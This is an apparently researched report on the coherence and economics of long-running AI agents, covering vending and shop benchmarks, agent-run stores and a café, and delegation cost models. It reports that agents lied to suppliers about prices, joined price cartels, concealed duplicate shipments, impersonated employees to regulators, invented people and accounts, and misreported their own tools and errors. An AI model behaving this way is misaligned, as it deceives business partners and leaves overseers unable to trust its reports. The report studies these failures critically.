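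Some agents get good prices by lying. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. Another time, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its purchasing history. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Lying of this kind is therefore compatible with coherence. Grok 4.7 even wrote a policy of concealing duplicate shipments into its notes. An agent that does this is keeping to a plan over a long run, but few owners would want to leave it unsupervised.

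### Competing machines

In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and agree on prices, but each is scored on its own balance. In four games against each other, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. GPT-6 Sol and Grok each made about a quarter less than they had alone, and Opus 5.5 made about an eighth less.

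Agreements between agents have been fragile. In an earlier set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it kept lying to suppliers. These games are a harder test of judgment than the solo version because a good price depends on what rivals do next. They are less useful for measuring coherence because an agent with perfect memory can still lose a price war.

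### An online shop with slow feedback

In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) set out to test coherence directly. They define it as the capacity to "preserve purposeful behavior across extended horizons while adapting decisions to accumulated evidence." Under this definition, an agent is incoherent if it sticks to a plan that has stopped working.

The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and can act twice a day. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list up to 50 products at a time from a catalogue of 98,843, taken from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. It holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop immediately buys the item from a supplier, and the customer's money comes in only after delivery and a further delay. A sudden success can therefore leave the shop short of cash. The expected number of orders per hour for a product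 is

orders = D × w × r × ℓ × (p / p₀)^(−ε)

where D is the real demand for that product on that date, w is the hour's share of the day, r depends on the shop's rating, ℓ on how visible the listing is, p is the price, p₀ a reference price and ε the customers' sensitivity to price. If ε is 2, charging 10% above the reference price loses about 17% of orders. Refunds and bad reviews appear later and pull down r, which reduces sales of everything in the shop. So the agent has to work out which product caused the damage, days after it chose to list it.

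Eight models each ran three times in a simple harness, ReAct, and three times in Hermes, which adds code execution, planning and longer-term memory. The activity figures are the share of decision points at which the agent took any action during its least active 30 days.

| Model | Final assets, ReAct (thousand yuan) | Lowest activity | Final assets, Hermes (thousand yuan) | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
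| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 11% | 59.5 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 99% | 52.9 | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 53% | 42.3 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 45% | 35.6 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 11% | 24.0 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 31% | 16.7 | 33% |

Three people who had never run an online shop averaged 217,600 yuan and stayed active throughout. The best agent made 27.3% of that. The Hermes harness raised final assets by 53% on average, so the harness matters here, as it did in the games. Qwen3.7-Max's lead is uncertain because its three Hermes runs had very different results.

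Several agents became less active as the simulated year went on. In Hermes, Qwen3.7-Max acted at 62% of decision points in the first quarter of the year and 37% in the last. A Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points. Another Qwen3.7-Max agent mistakenly concluded on day 282 that the year would end on day 285, and stopped filling empty slots until that day had passed.

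In one run, Opus 4.8 failed in a different way. It concluded that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. This was false, because each product in the simulation has its own demand, but the agent acted on it for most of the year and shrank its shop from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Better memory would not have helped here, nor with Opus 4.7's false theory of clicking in ARC-AGI-3.

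### Losing the thread or choosing badly

GPT-5.6 Sol's runs in the simple harness are the most useful for separating coherence from judgment. The agent was active at nearly every decision point, kept all 50 slots full and got almost the same result each time. It was coherent in the ordinary sense, yet it made less than a fifth of what the human beginners did. Its profit margin was higher, at 51% against their 35%, but it handled only 996 orders to their 9,442. The people moved to more expensive products as their cash grew and changed their selection with the seasons. The agent seems to have settled for a small, profitable business when a much larger one was available. Shi and colleagues would call some of this a failure of strategic coherence, because the evidence for a better policy kept accumulating, but it could as easily be called poor business sense.

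Shi and colleagues wrote a very simple program that helps show how much steadiness achieves by itself. It checks the shop daily, drops products that are inactive or have supplier problems, and replaces them with products from a market report. It applies these rules consistently, and they involve almost no judgment. The program made 24,500 yuan, more than six of the sixteen combinations of model and harness did. The best agents earned over twice as much despite being much less regular, so their choices must have been considerably better than the program's. The beginners were steady and also made good choices.

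Some agents fail too early for the length of the run to be the cause. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a similar test, had 18 models each run an online shop for five simulated years, one at a time. Two GPT-5.5 runs managed their cash so badly that they were bankrupt by day 17, before any sales revenue had reached the account. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, multiplying its starting money about 14 times, but came 16th for avoiding fraud. The test also makes bargaining easier to interpret, because fixed rules decide every supplier's price and concession. A language model only puts those decisions into words, so an agent cannot talk it into an unrealistic discount.

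### Where ordinary software is stronger

All of these tests cover the shop's end of the supply chain. Planning lorry routes, scheduling warehouse shifts and assigning freight are different problems, because a firm can usually write the goal and the limits as numbers and give them to optimisation software, which then tracks every order. Even the one-line stock rule for the vending machine always counts the cans on their way. An agent that did such work by reasoning through each order would bring back a risk of error that firms removed long ago.

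An agent could write or run the optimisation software itself, but that may still be hard, since Opus 4.8's lowest scores in *EdgeBench* came in combinatorial optimisation, the mathematics behind routing and scheduling. A more natural job for an agent is the work around the calculation, such as reading a supplier's vague email, noticing that a delivery date has moved, changing the program's inputs and persuading someone to send a replacement. Vending-Bench 2 tests much of that work, where a memory lapse can do damage that the optimiser would not detect.

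### What a simulated market leaves out

Every simulated shop in this section has customers from the start, which a new business isn't guaranteed. Vending-Bench gives each product a basic level of sales, and *MerchantBench* bases demand on the histories of products that were already selling. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up businesses and run them in the real world. One of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

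The tests are also easier than running a real business because simulated helpers do as they are told, and a simulated supplier who has been lied to can't warn others or sue. But the owner of a real shop could step in when the agent starts writing to the FBI, and a real supplier could call to ask why the same order has arrived four times. A simulation without such interventions can exaggerate how much one early mistake would cost, and it doesn't measure how much human time the interventions would take.

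## Agents observed in real businesses and offices

The simulated shops had obliging customers and helpers. In a real business, customers lie, staff arrive late, and laws apply that nobody told the agent about. Watching an agent there can reveal problems that a test designer would not anticipate. Since 2025, a few organisations have let agents run small businesses or attempt work done by their own employees. Their reports are harder to interpret than a benchmark score because each business is a single case and people repeatedly intervened.

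### A shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler the agent was emailing, without telling it.

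The agent quickly found suppliers, even for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful goods, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and selling a large batch at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

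Customers also talked the agent into discounts. One pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly every customer was an Anthropic employee. The agent agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Turning down $100 for a $15 purchase was bad judgment, but bringing back the discounts was a failure of coherence, because the agent had made the right decision and did not keep to it.

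It also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment service. On 31 March it reported a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, a person who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking firm and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional home address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

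The agent then realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes recorded a meeting at which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as a joke. No such meeting took place, but the agent went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. It escalated like the first *Vending-Bench* collapse, in which a mistake about a delivery led to emails to the FBI, but this time the agent recovered, apparently by adopting another false belief that happened to be harmless.

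### What newer models and procedures fixed

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI and related companies. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), their sales totaled just over $14,000, and no agent had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from Andon Labs staff. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a happy hour where everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By its own estimate, it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40. After someone asked whether this was viable, it consulted Andon Labs and cancelled the orders.

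A person still had to approve every purchase. This check also protected the business when customers copied an Andon employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up from December, describes the second phase of the company's own shop, which improved considerably and largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and a way to collect payment in advance. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also prompted it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product.

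Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. In the compounding-error model, they increase the share of mistakes the agent catches. Displaying costs also left the agent less to remember, since it could see what a cube cost.

A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. The critic in the Remote Labor Index harness may have been more useful because it could compare finished files with a client's brief, whereas the chief executive relied heavily on the shopkeeper's reports.

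Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures over the same period, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is impossible to tell how much each change contributed. The newer agents were still gullible. They were ready to sign a contract fixing January's price for onions until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Anthropic then lent the agent to the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

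Andon Labs often saw several attempts a day by these customers to fool each agent, far more than an ordinary office shop would face. The losses therefore exaggerate how badly an agent would do with honest customers, though a shop open to the public can't keep dishonest ones out.

### A store, a café and four radio stations

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that serve the public. The results below come from etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) for the store, the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) for the café, and Barrett Media (2026) for the radio stations.

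| Business | Models | Starting money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude | $100,000 | About $20,000 in revenue and just over $60,000 left after five months |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini | Over $21,000 | Over $5,700 in sales and under $5,000 left after its first few weeks |
| Four radio stations | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok | $20 each | A few hundred dollars of revenue in total after about six months |

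The radio stations had too little money for their results to mean much. One station's agent found a sponsor that paid $45, and another's spent its budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

The store and the café are more informative, and the agents set both up fairly well. The store's agent, Luna, chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The café's agent, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. This took a lot of correspondence with real companies and officials, and is good evidence that agents can organise a complicated real-world project with people on hand to help. However, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed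 an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

The agents did worse once the businesses were open. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid having fresh ones spoil. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the baristas put such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

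In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the context window, saying that the agent forgets what it has bought once an old order drops out of the window. This could well explain the surplus bread and napkins, as in the vending machine example where an agent forgot the cans already on order. It does not explain the eggs, since Mona could not have learned from even a perfect record of past orders that the café had no stove.

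Luna's best-known lapse involved an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Andon Labs eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. LobsterBlog, citing a report in TIME, adds that Luna first proposed a formal warning and changed its recommendation after a manager asked a leading question. Headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstated Luna's role.

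The problem persisted with a newer model. In July, with Claude Fable 5 running the store, an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened 91 minutes late, and Luna logged "no issue". Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that left the store with no staff and forced it to close. Each approval may have been reasonable by itself, but Luna needed to check it against the rota. When an employee asked for a small advance on her pay, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

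The store's losses are weaker evidence about the agent than these lapses are. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), so five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the store's revenue. Running the AI added about $20,000 in costs. Luna made the losses worse by asking $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, but an experienced shopkeeper might have lost money there too. Nobody ran a similar store with a human manager for comparison.

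### How much people still did

In both businesses, people did all the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs the store's workers. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. According to etailment, Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. Employees also did some of the managing. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told *The New York Times* that she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things.

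These hours count as supervision, and leaving them out makes the agent look more independent than it is. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's own voice, the agent says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. But an agent's description of its own work is weak evidence. In 2025 a GPT-5 agent told Andon Labs it was using a tool to fill Amazon shopping carts. The tool didn't exist, but when questioned, the agent gave its name and a list of its inputs.

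The organisations reporting these results also have something to gain. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs builds its reputation by testing agents in public. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing. Both companies have published many embarrassing failures, so they are not simply advertising success. But a strange failure gets more attention than a week of correct bread orders, which probably makes the agents seem more erratic than they are.

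Details also change as the stories spread. Entrepreneur wrote that Luna was "down $62,000", but LobsterBlog gave the remaining balance as $61,186, so the loss was about $39,000. In April, Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss!* (2026) called the store "reportedly profitable", but later reports contradict this.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, where the people judging the results know exactly what they need. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho describes giving agents three tasks and asking whether he would use what they produced. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task.

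In the first, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Ho thought this would take a person several days. Claude Code quickly made a working page, but many of the page's predictions differed greatly from those of the real model, and the page lacked a feature for comparing settings.

For the second, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a forecasting survey from data that Ho supplied. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds of feedback. The revisions fixed some faults but introduced others. He concluded that it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch, so the agent had taken up his time without saving him any.

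The agents did worst at copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. This was the easiest task for a person, though it takes about two hours of tedious work. Claude, working in a browser, struggled even to copy the text and resorted to reading it one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the newsletter to more than ten thousand subscribers.

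Ho gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of completing each task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He deliberately chose tasks that would be hard for AI, and he was the only judge. Much better models have appeared since February, so his trial is most useful as a description of what went wrong.

### Two-thirds of the rubric

The Epoch Automation Reports extended Ho's trial to more of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored six models against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But if an employee had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

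One of the failures came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models. Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low. In 22% of the runs, the model under test ran out of room before it could answer. Looking at a few of the empty responses would normally reveal this common mistake. Astra noticed that these runs had failed but presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

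This is worse than an obvious error because the result looks plausible to someone reading only the final write-up. To find the mistake, a supervisor has to check the individual runs and recognize an exhausted budget. Astra had kept to the task and had the evidence available, but it accepted a false explanation without testing it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

The other failure came when Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style and asked it to design a chart. It packed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, whereas an Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. A longer memory would not have helped much, since the model already had the examples. It needed to work out what they had in common, including what the designers left out.

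Agents did better at clearly defined work, and Epoch has partly handed over one such task, making basic charts. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time. That may be reliable enough, because an employee can quickly check a simple chart, unlike a research finding. Epoch removed this task from the evaluation, so the 65% average covers only work that agents cannot yet do well enough. An average calculated this way will understate progress as more tasks are removed.

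An agent that scores 65% may also be much less than two-thirds of the way to doing the work alone, because partial scores can improve for a long time before a supervisor can stop correcting the work. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, all of which must be met for the work to be fully acceptable, and an agent meets each one independently. At 65% per criterion, it would produce fully acceptable work about once in 5,000 attempts. At 95% it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. In practice, successes cluster on the easier tasks, so the acceptance rate should rise earlier and less steeply than this.

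### Success by task length inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have much larger samples of agents at work. OpenAI published monthly success rates for tasks of different lengths in September 2026 and extended them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini Argon. Most of the work is technical, which is the agents' strongest field. The figures are useful because they show how agents handle such work when the tasks come from colleagues instead of a test designer, but they cannot show how agents would do in a café.

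In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares the 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with the roughly nine and six hours projected from general benchmark scores.

Those projections go beyond what METR has measured. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Four hours is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. The comparison favors the benchmark, because newer models would presumably have longer horizons, but it suggests that some of the gap comes from the projection.

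Much of the remaining gap arises because METR times people who are new to the work, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten leaves gaps of factors of about three and four against the projections, and about one and a half and three against the measured horizon. Real work also includes vague requests and broken tools, which benchmark designers try to remove because a program has to score the result.

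Vague requests matter more than one might expect, because they can defeat an agent even when the task is short. Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard rate on clear requests, and that a certain share of requests is impossible to complete as written:

| Half-life on clear requests | Impossible requests | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | None | 77 minutes | 4.0 hours |
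| 4 hours | 10% | 41 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 4 hours | 15% | 21 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 15% | 42 minutes | 6.1 hours |

If 15% of requests are impossible, the 80% horizon falls by almost three-quarters and the 50% horizon by less than a quarter. Naam argues that uncertainty about his adjustment for impossible requests does not change his overall conclusions. He is probably right that no plausible correction would turn 16 minutes into nine hours, but a modest error in the adjustment could easily double or halve the 16-minute figure.

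People who trust the benchmarks can reply that they expected a gap. Naam acknowledges that both METR and *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, warned that real tasks might differ from test tasks. A constant gap would also only delay the same growth. If horizons double every four months, agents would make up the 33-fold difference at OpenAI in about 20 months.

Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did. The second and fourth rows of the table show one way this could happen while agents improve quickly. If employees delegate vaguer work as they come to trust the agents, the half-life on clear requests can double while the 80% horizon barely grows.

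OpenAI's own figures suggest faster progress in the 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. If their success rate falls with task length as steeply as in METR's results, their 50% horizon more than tripled in those seven months, doubling about every four months. Agents inside OpenAI therefore seem to be improving at long technical tasks about as quickly as the benchmarks suggest, but they still seem much less dependable on short tasks than the benchmarks imply.

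## How longer unsupervised runs change the cost of a task

A firm's gain from longer runs depends on how much time its people still spend on each job. The argument that this gain would come as a jump rests on three premises: people have to step in less often as runs lengthen, customers accept or reject work as a whole, and an agent can do consecutive steps of a workflow without a person between them.

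### Fewer handovers

Suppose a job would take a person eight hours, and that each time the agent stops, someone spends 20 minutes checking and correcting its work and briefing it for the next run. The length of a run here means how long a person would take to do the work the agent completes before it stops.

| Length of each run | Handovers | Human time | Labour saved | Hours of work done per human hour |
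|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 5.3 hours | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 1.3 hours | 83% | 6 |
| 8 hours | 1 | 20 minutes | 96% | 24 |

Making runs longer soon stops saving much more labour. On an eight-hour job, going from two-hour to eight-hour runs saves only one more hour, and no agent can save more than eight. But the amount of work one supervisor can oversee equals the length of a run divided by the length of a handover, so the same change quadruples it, and it has no ceiling. A bicycle maker that needs one advertisement would get most of the benefit from two-hour runs, while an agency with more clients than editors could take on four times as many jobs if runs lasted eight hours. "Discontinuous" may therefore describe the change in output per supervisor, but not the change in labour saved.

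Even output per supervisor rises only in proportion to run length. If runs doubled in length every four months, as the 50% horizon inside OpenAI seems to have done, they would take eight months to go from two hours to eight, which is fast but not sudden.

Longer runs may also take longer to check. Suppose a handover takes 10 minutes plus 5 minutes for every hour of work in the run. A two-hour run still needs 20 minutes, but an eight-hour run needs 50, so a supervisor gets 9.6 hours of work done per hour instead of the 24 they would get if every handover took 20 minutes. Even longer runs would keep the figure below 12, because each hour of work adds 5 minutes of checking.

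The amount of checking needed depends on the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A reviewer with a list of those two changes could have spotted the mistake quickly, and such a list need not grow much as runs get longer. Research is harder to check this way because a false finding can come from any step.

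Supervision also takes time outside handovers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the value and energy use of AI work, counts set-up, prompting, monitoring, correction and waiting for output as the expert's time. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks on research into neural-network design, and a person oversaw it for one to two hours a day during active phases. The agent was working for only about a tenth of the ten weeks, or roughly 170 hours. If the active phases filled the whole period, the oversight took 70 to 140 hours, so the agent did far less than 24 hours of work per human hour.

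### When delegating pays

Someone who delegates a job pays for the agent's run and for checking the result, whatever happens. If the work fails the check, assume that the person then does the whole job by hand. Let R be the running cost, C the checking cost, H the cost of the human doing the job and p the agent's chance of success:

expected cost = R + C + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when

p > (R + C) / H

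If a job takes a person eight hours at $60 an hour, H is $480. If running the agent costs $40 and the job is a report that a colleague can check in 20 minutes, for $20, delegating saves money on average if the agent succeeds more than 12.5% of the time. If the job is an hour-long film, the reviewer has to watch it at normal speed, note the faults and look through the unused footage for better shots. If this takes four hours, at a cost of $240, the agent has to succeed more than 58% of the time. At a 60% success rate, delegating saves an average of $228 per report and $8 per film.

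Cheaper checking would therefore lower the cost of video work as much as better editing would. An AI reviewer could make checking cheaper, but the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index passed more than twice as much of the newest agents' work as human reviewers did.

The index also allows a rough calculation with real prices. Its median project cost $200, and checking the work at the same wage would cost about $11. If an agent used its whole July computing allowance, delegating would save money at a success rate above 31% with the usual $50 limit, or above 81% with Claude Fable 5's $150 limit. The best agent in November succeeded on 41.3% of projects, so whether it was worth using would have depended heavily on how far below the limit its computing bill stayed.

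Under this rule, a firm with many similar jobs would delegate none of them just below the threshold and all of them just above it. The average saving, pH − R − C, is zero at the threshold and rises smoothly from there, so the amount of delegated work can jump without any jump in costs.

### Work that is nearly right

The rule also assumes that a failed job is worthless, but a rejected draft often saves some work. If it saves 30% of the labour of redoing the film, the required success rate falls from 58% to 40%. If it saves 60%, delegating saves money even if the agent never delivers an acceptable film. A firm that can reuse rejected drafts therefore starts to benefit long before the agent is dependable, and its gains arrive more gradually.

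*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial from complete success. Experienced workers used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate models' responses to more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. A score of 4 to 6 meant the response was useful with edits, and a score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept it as it was. Across 41 models, 60% of responses scored at least 7.

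Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. At an average success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long lowered the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Because the decline is so gradual, there is no particular length at which models switch from succeeding to failing, and each new model does a little better on short and long tasks alike. But the tasks were self-contained requests for written responses, so the finding may not apply to a day of work in which actions depend on earlier ones.

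Partial work can also be worth less than its score suggests. Agents met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria, but Epoch AI wouldn't have accepted any of their work from an employee. The assumption that partial work is worth nothing is probably too strong for first drafts and about right for work whose faults are hard to find.

### One weak task in a larger process

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a bad result in one can spoil the others. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave economists a standard model of this, named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The quality q of a task is the share of the product's maximum value that remains, on average, after a worker has done it. Mistakes in different tasks are independent. Apart from capital and a scale factor, expected output is

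output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The compounding-error model has the same form. If ten tasks each have a quality of 0.9, the product keeps 35% of its value, and perfecting one task adds 4 percentage points. If the other nine are already perfect, the same improvement adds 10 points. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. For automation, it implies that improving a task adds the most value when the other tasks are already done well.

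In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) added a choice between people and machines. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and spending more time on a task raises its quality. The firm can rent a machine to do any task at a fixed quality, which leaves the worker more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, sets out the algebra. Suppose a worker does four tasks, each at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine of quality θ takes over one task, the worker spends a third more time on each of the others, which raises their quality to 4/3. Output becomes θ × (4/3)³, or 2.37θ. Output rises whenever θ exceeds 0.42, so a machine less than half as good as the worker can still be an improvement.

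Now suppose θ is 1 and each machine costs 1.45, in units of the original output. With one machine, the firm keeps 2.37 − 1.45 = 0.92, which is less than the 1 it kept without machines. With two, it keeps 4 − 2.90 = 1.10, so renting two machines pays even though renting one does not. If machine quality rises smoothly, the firm uses no machines until θ reaches about 0.99, then rents two at once. At that point its output almost quadruples, but its profit stays the same.

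This is the clearest case in which a small gain in capability makes output jump, but it depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that quality rises in proportion to time without limit, although four times as many hours will not make an accurate spreadsheet four times as accurate. The second is that machines take up none of the worker's time. If the worker has to check their output, less time is left for the remaining tasks.

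The essay adds that a firm gains the most by automating the last human task in a job, because it doesn't save the whole wage until then. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that firms will wait until one task is left and then replace the job overnight. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans says only that adoption "can be lumpy", with firms buying a package of tools at once. *Workflows and Automation* describes a different mechanism that leads to a similar pattern. Doing one task makes people better at related ones, so they keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a group then adds little output, and automating the rest adds more.

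### Chaining steps together

Checking is central to a model by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. A firm has to complete a fixed sequence of steps. For each step, a person can do the work by hand, or have AI do it and check the output. AI can also do several neighbouring steps as a chain, in which case the person checks only the last. If the output fails the check, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds. The expected human time is

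cost of a chain = time to check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is now the AI's chance of getting a step right. For a single step, this gives the same threshold as the delegation rule, with a running cost of zero.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
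| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and AI does the last, which costs 25 + 6 + 4/0.9, or 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain costs 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The cheapest plan therefore gives AI a step it gets wrong 70% of the time, because bringing in a person halfway would cost more than starting again.

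Such a chain fails about three times in four, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions. One assumption is that checking the final output takes 4 units however long the chain is. If it took more than 9.1, the chain would lose its advantage. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that checking could take longer for longer chains, and argue that chains still save time if each added step increases checking time by less than the time needed to do that step separately.

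The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, so that trying again helps. But agents' repeated attempts at the same task mostly end the same way. If a chain that failed once would always fail, and the firm went back to the separate plan after one failed attempt, the average cost would be 30.3 and the saving would shrink from 56% to 14%.

### Where the costs bend

In this model, better AI lowers costs gradually until a new arrangement becomes worthwhile, and then lowers them faster. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with only the middle and last steps. AI quality, α, rises from 0 to 1, and AI succeeds at the hard step with probability α¹¹ and at the easy one with probability α. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the two steps cost 14. From 0.5 to about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and the cost falls to 10.3. Above that, AI does both in a chain, and the cost falls to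 4 as α reaches 1. The last 0.08 of improvement saves 6.3 units, compared with 3.7 for the 0.42 before it.

The cost of a task doesn't jump when the firm switches arrangements, because the old and new ones cost the same at that point. But the division of work changes abruptly, since a person who used to do the hard step by hand now sees nothing until the end. A supervisor's output can also jump, for the same reason as in the handover example.

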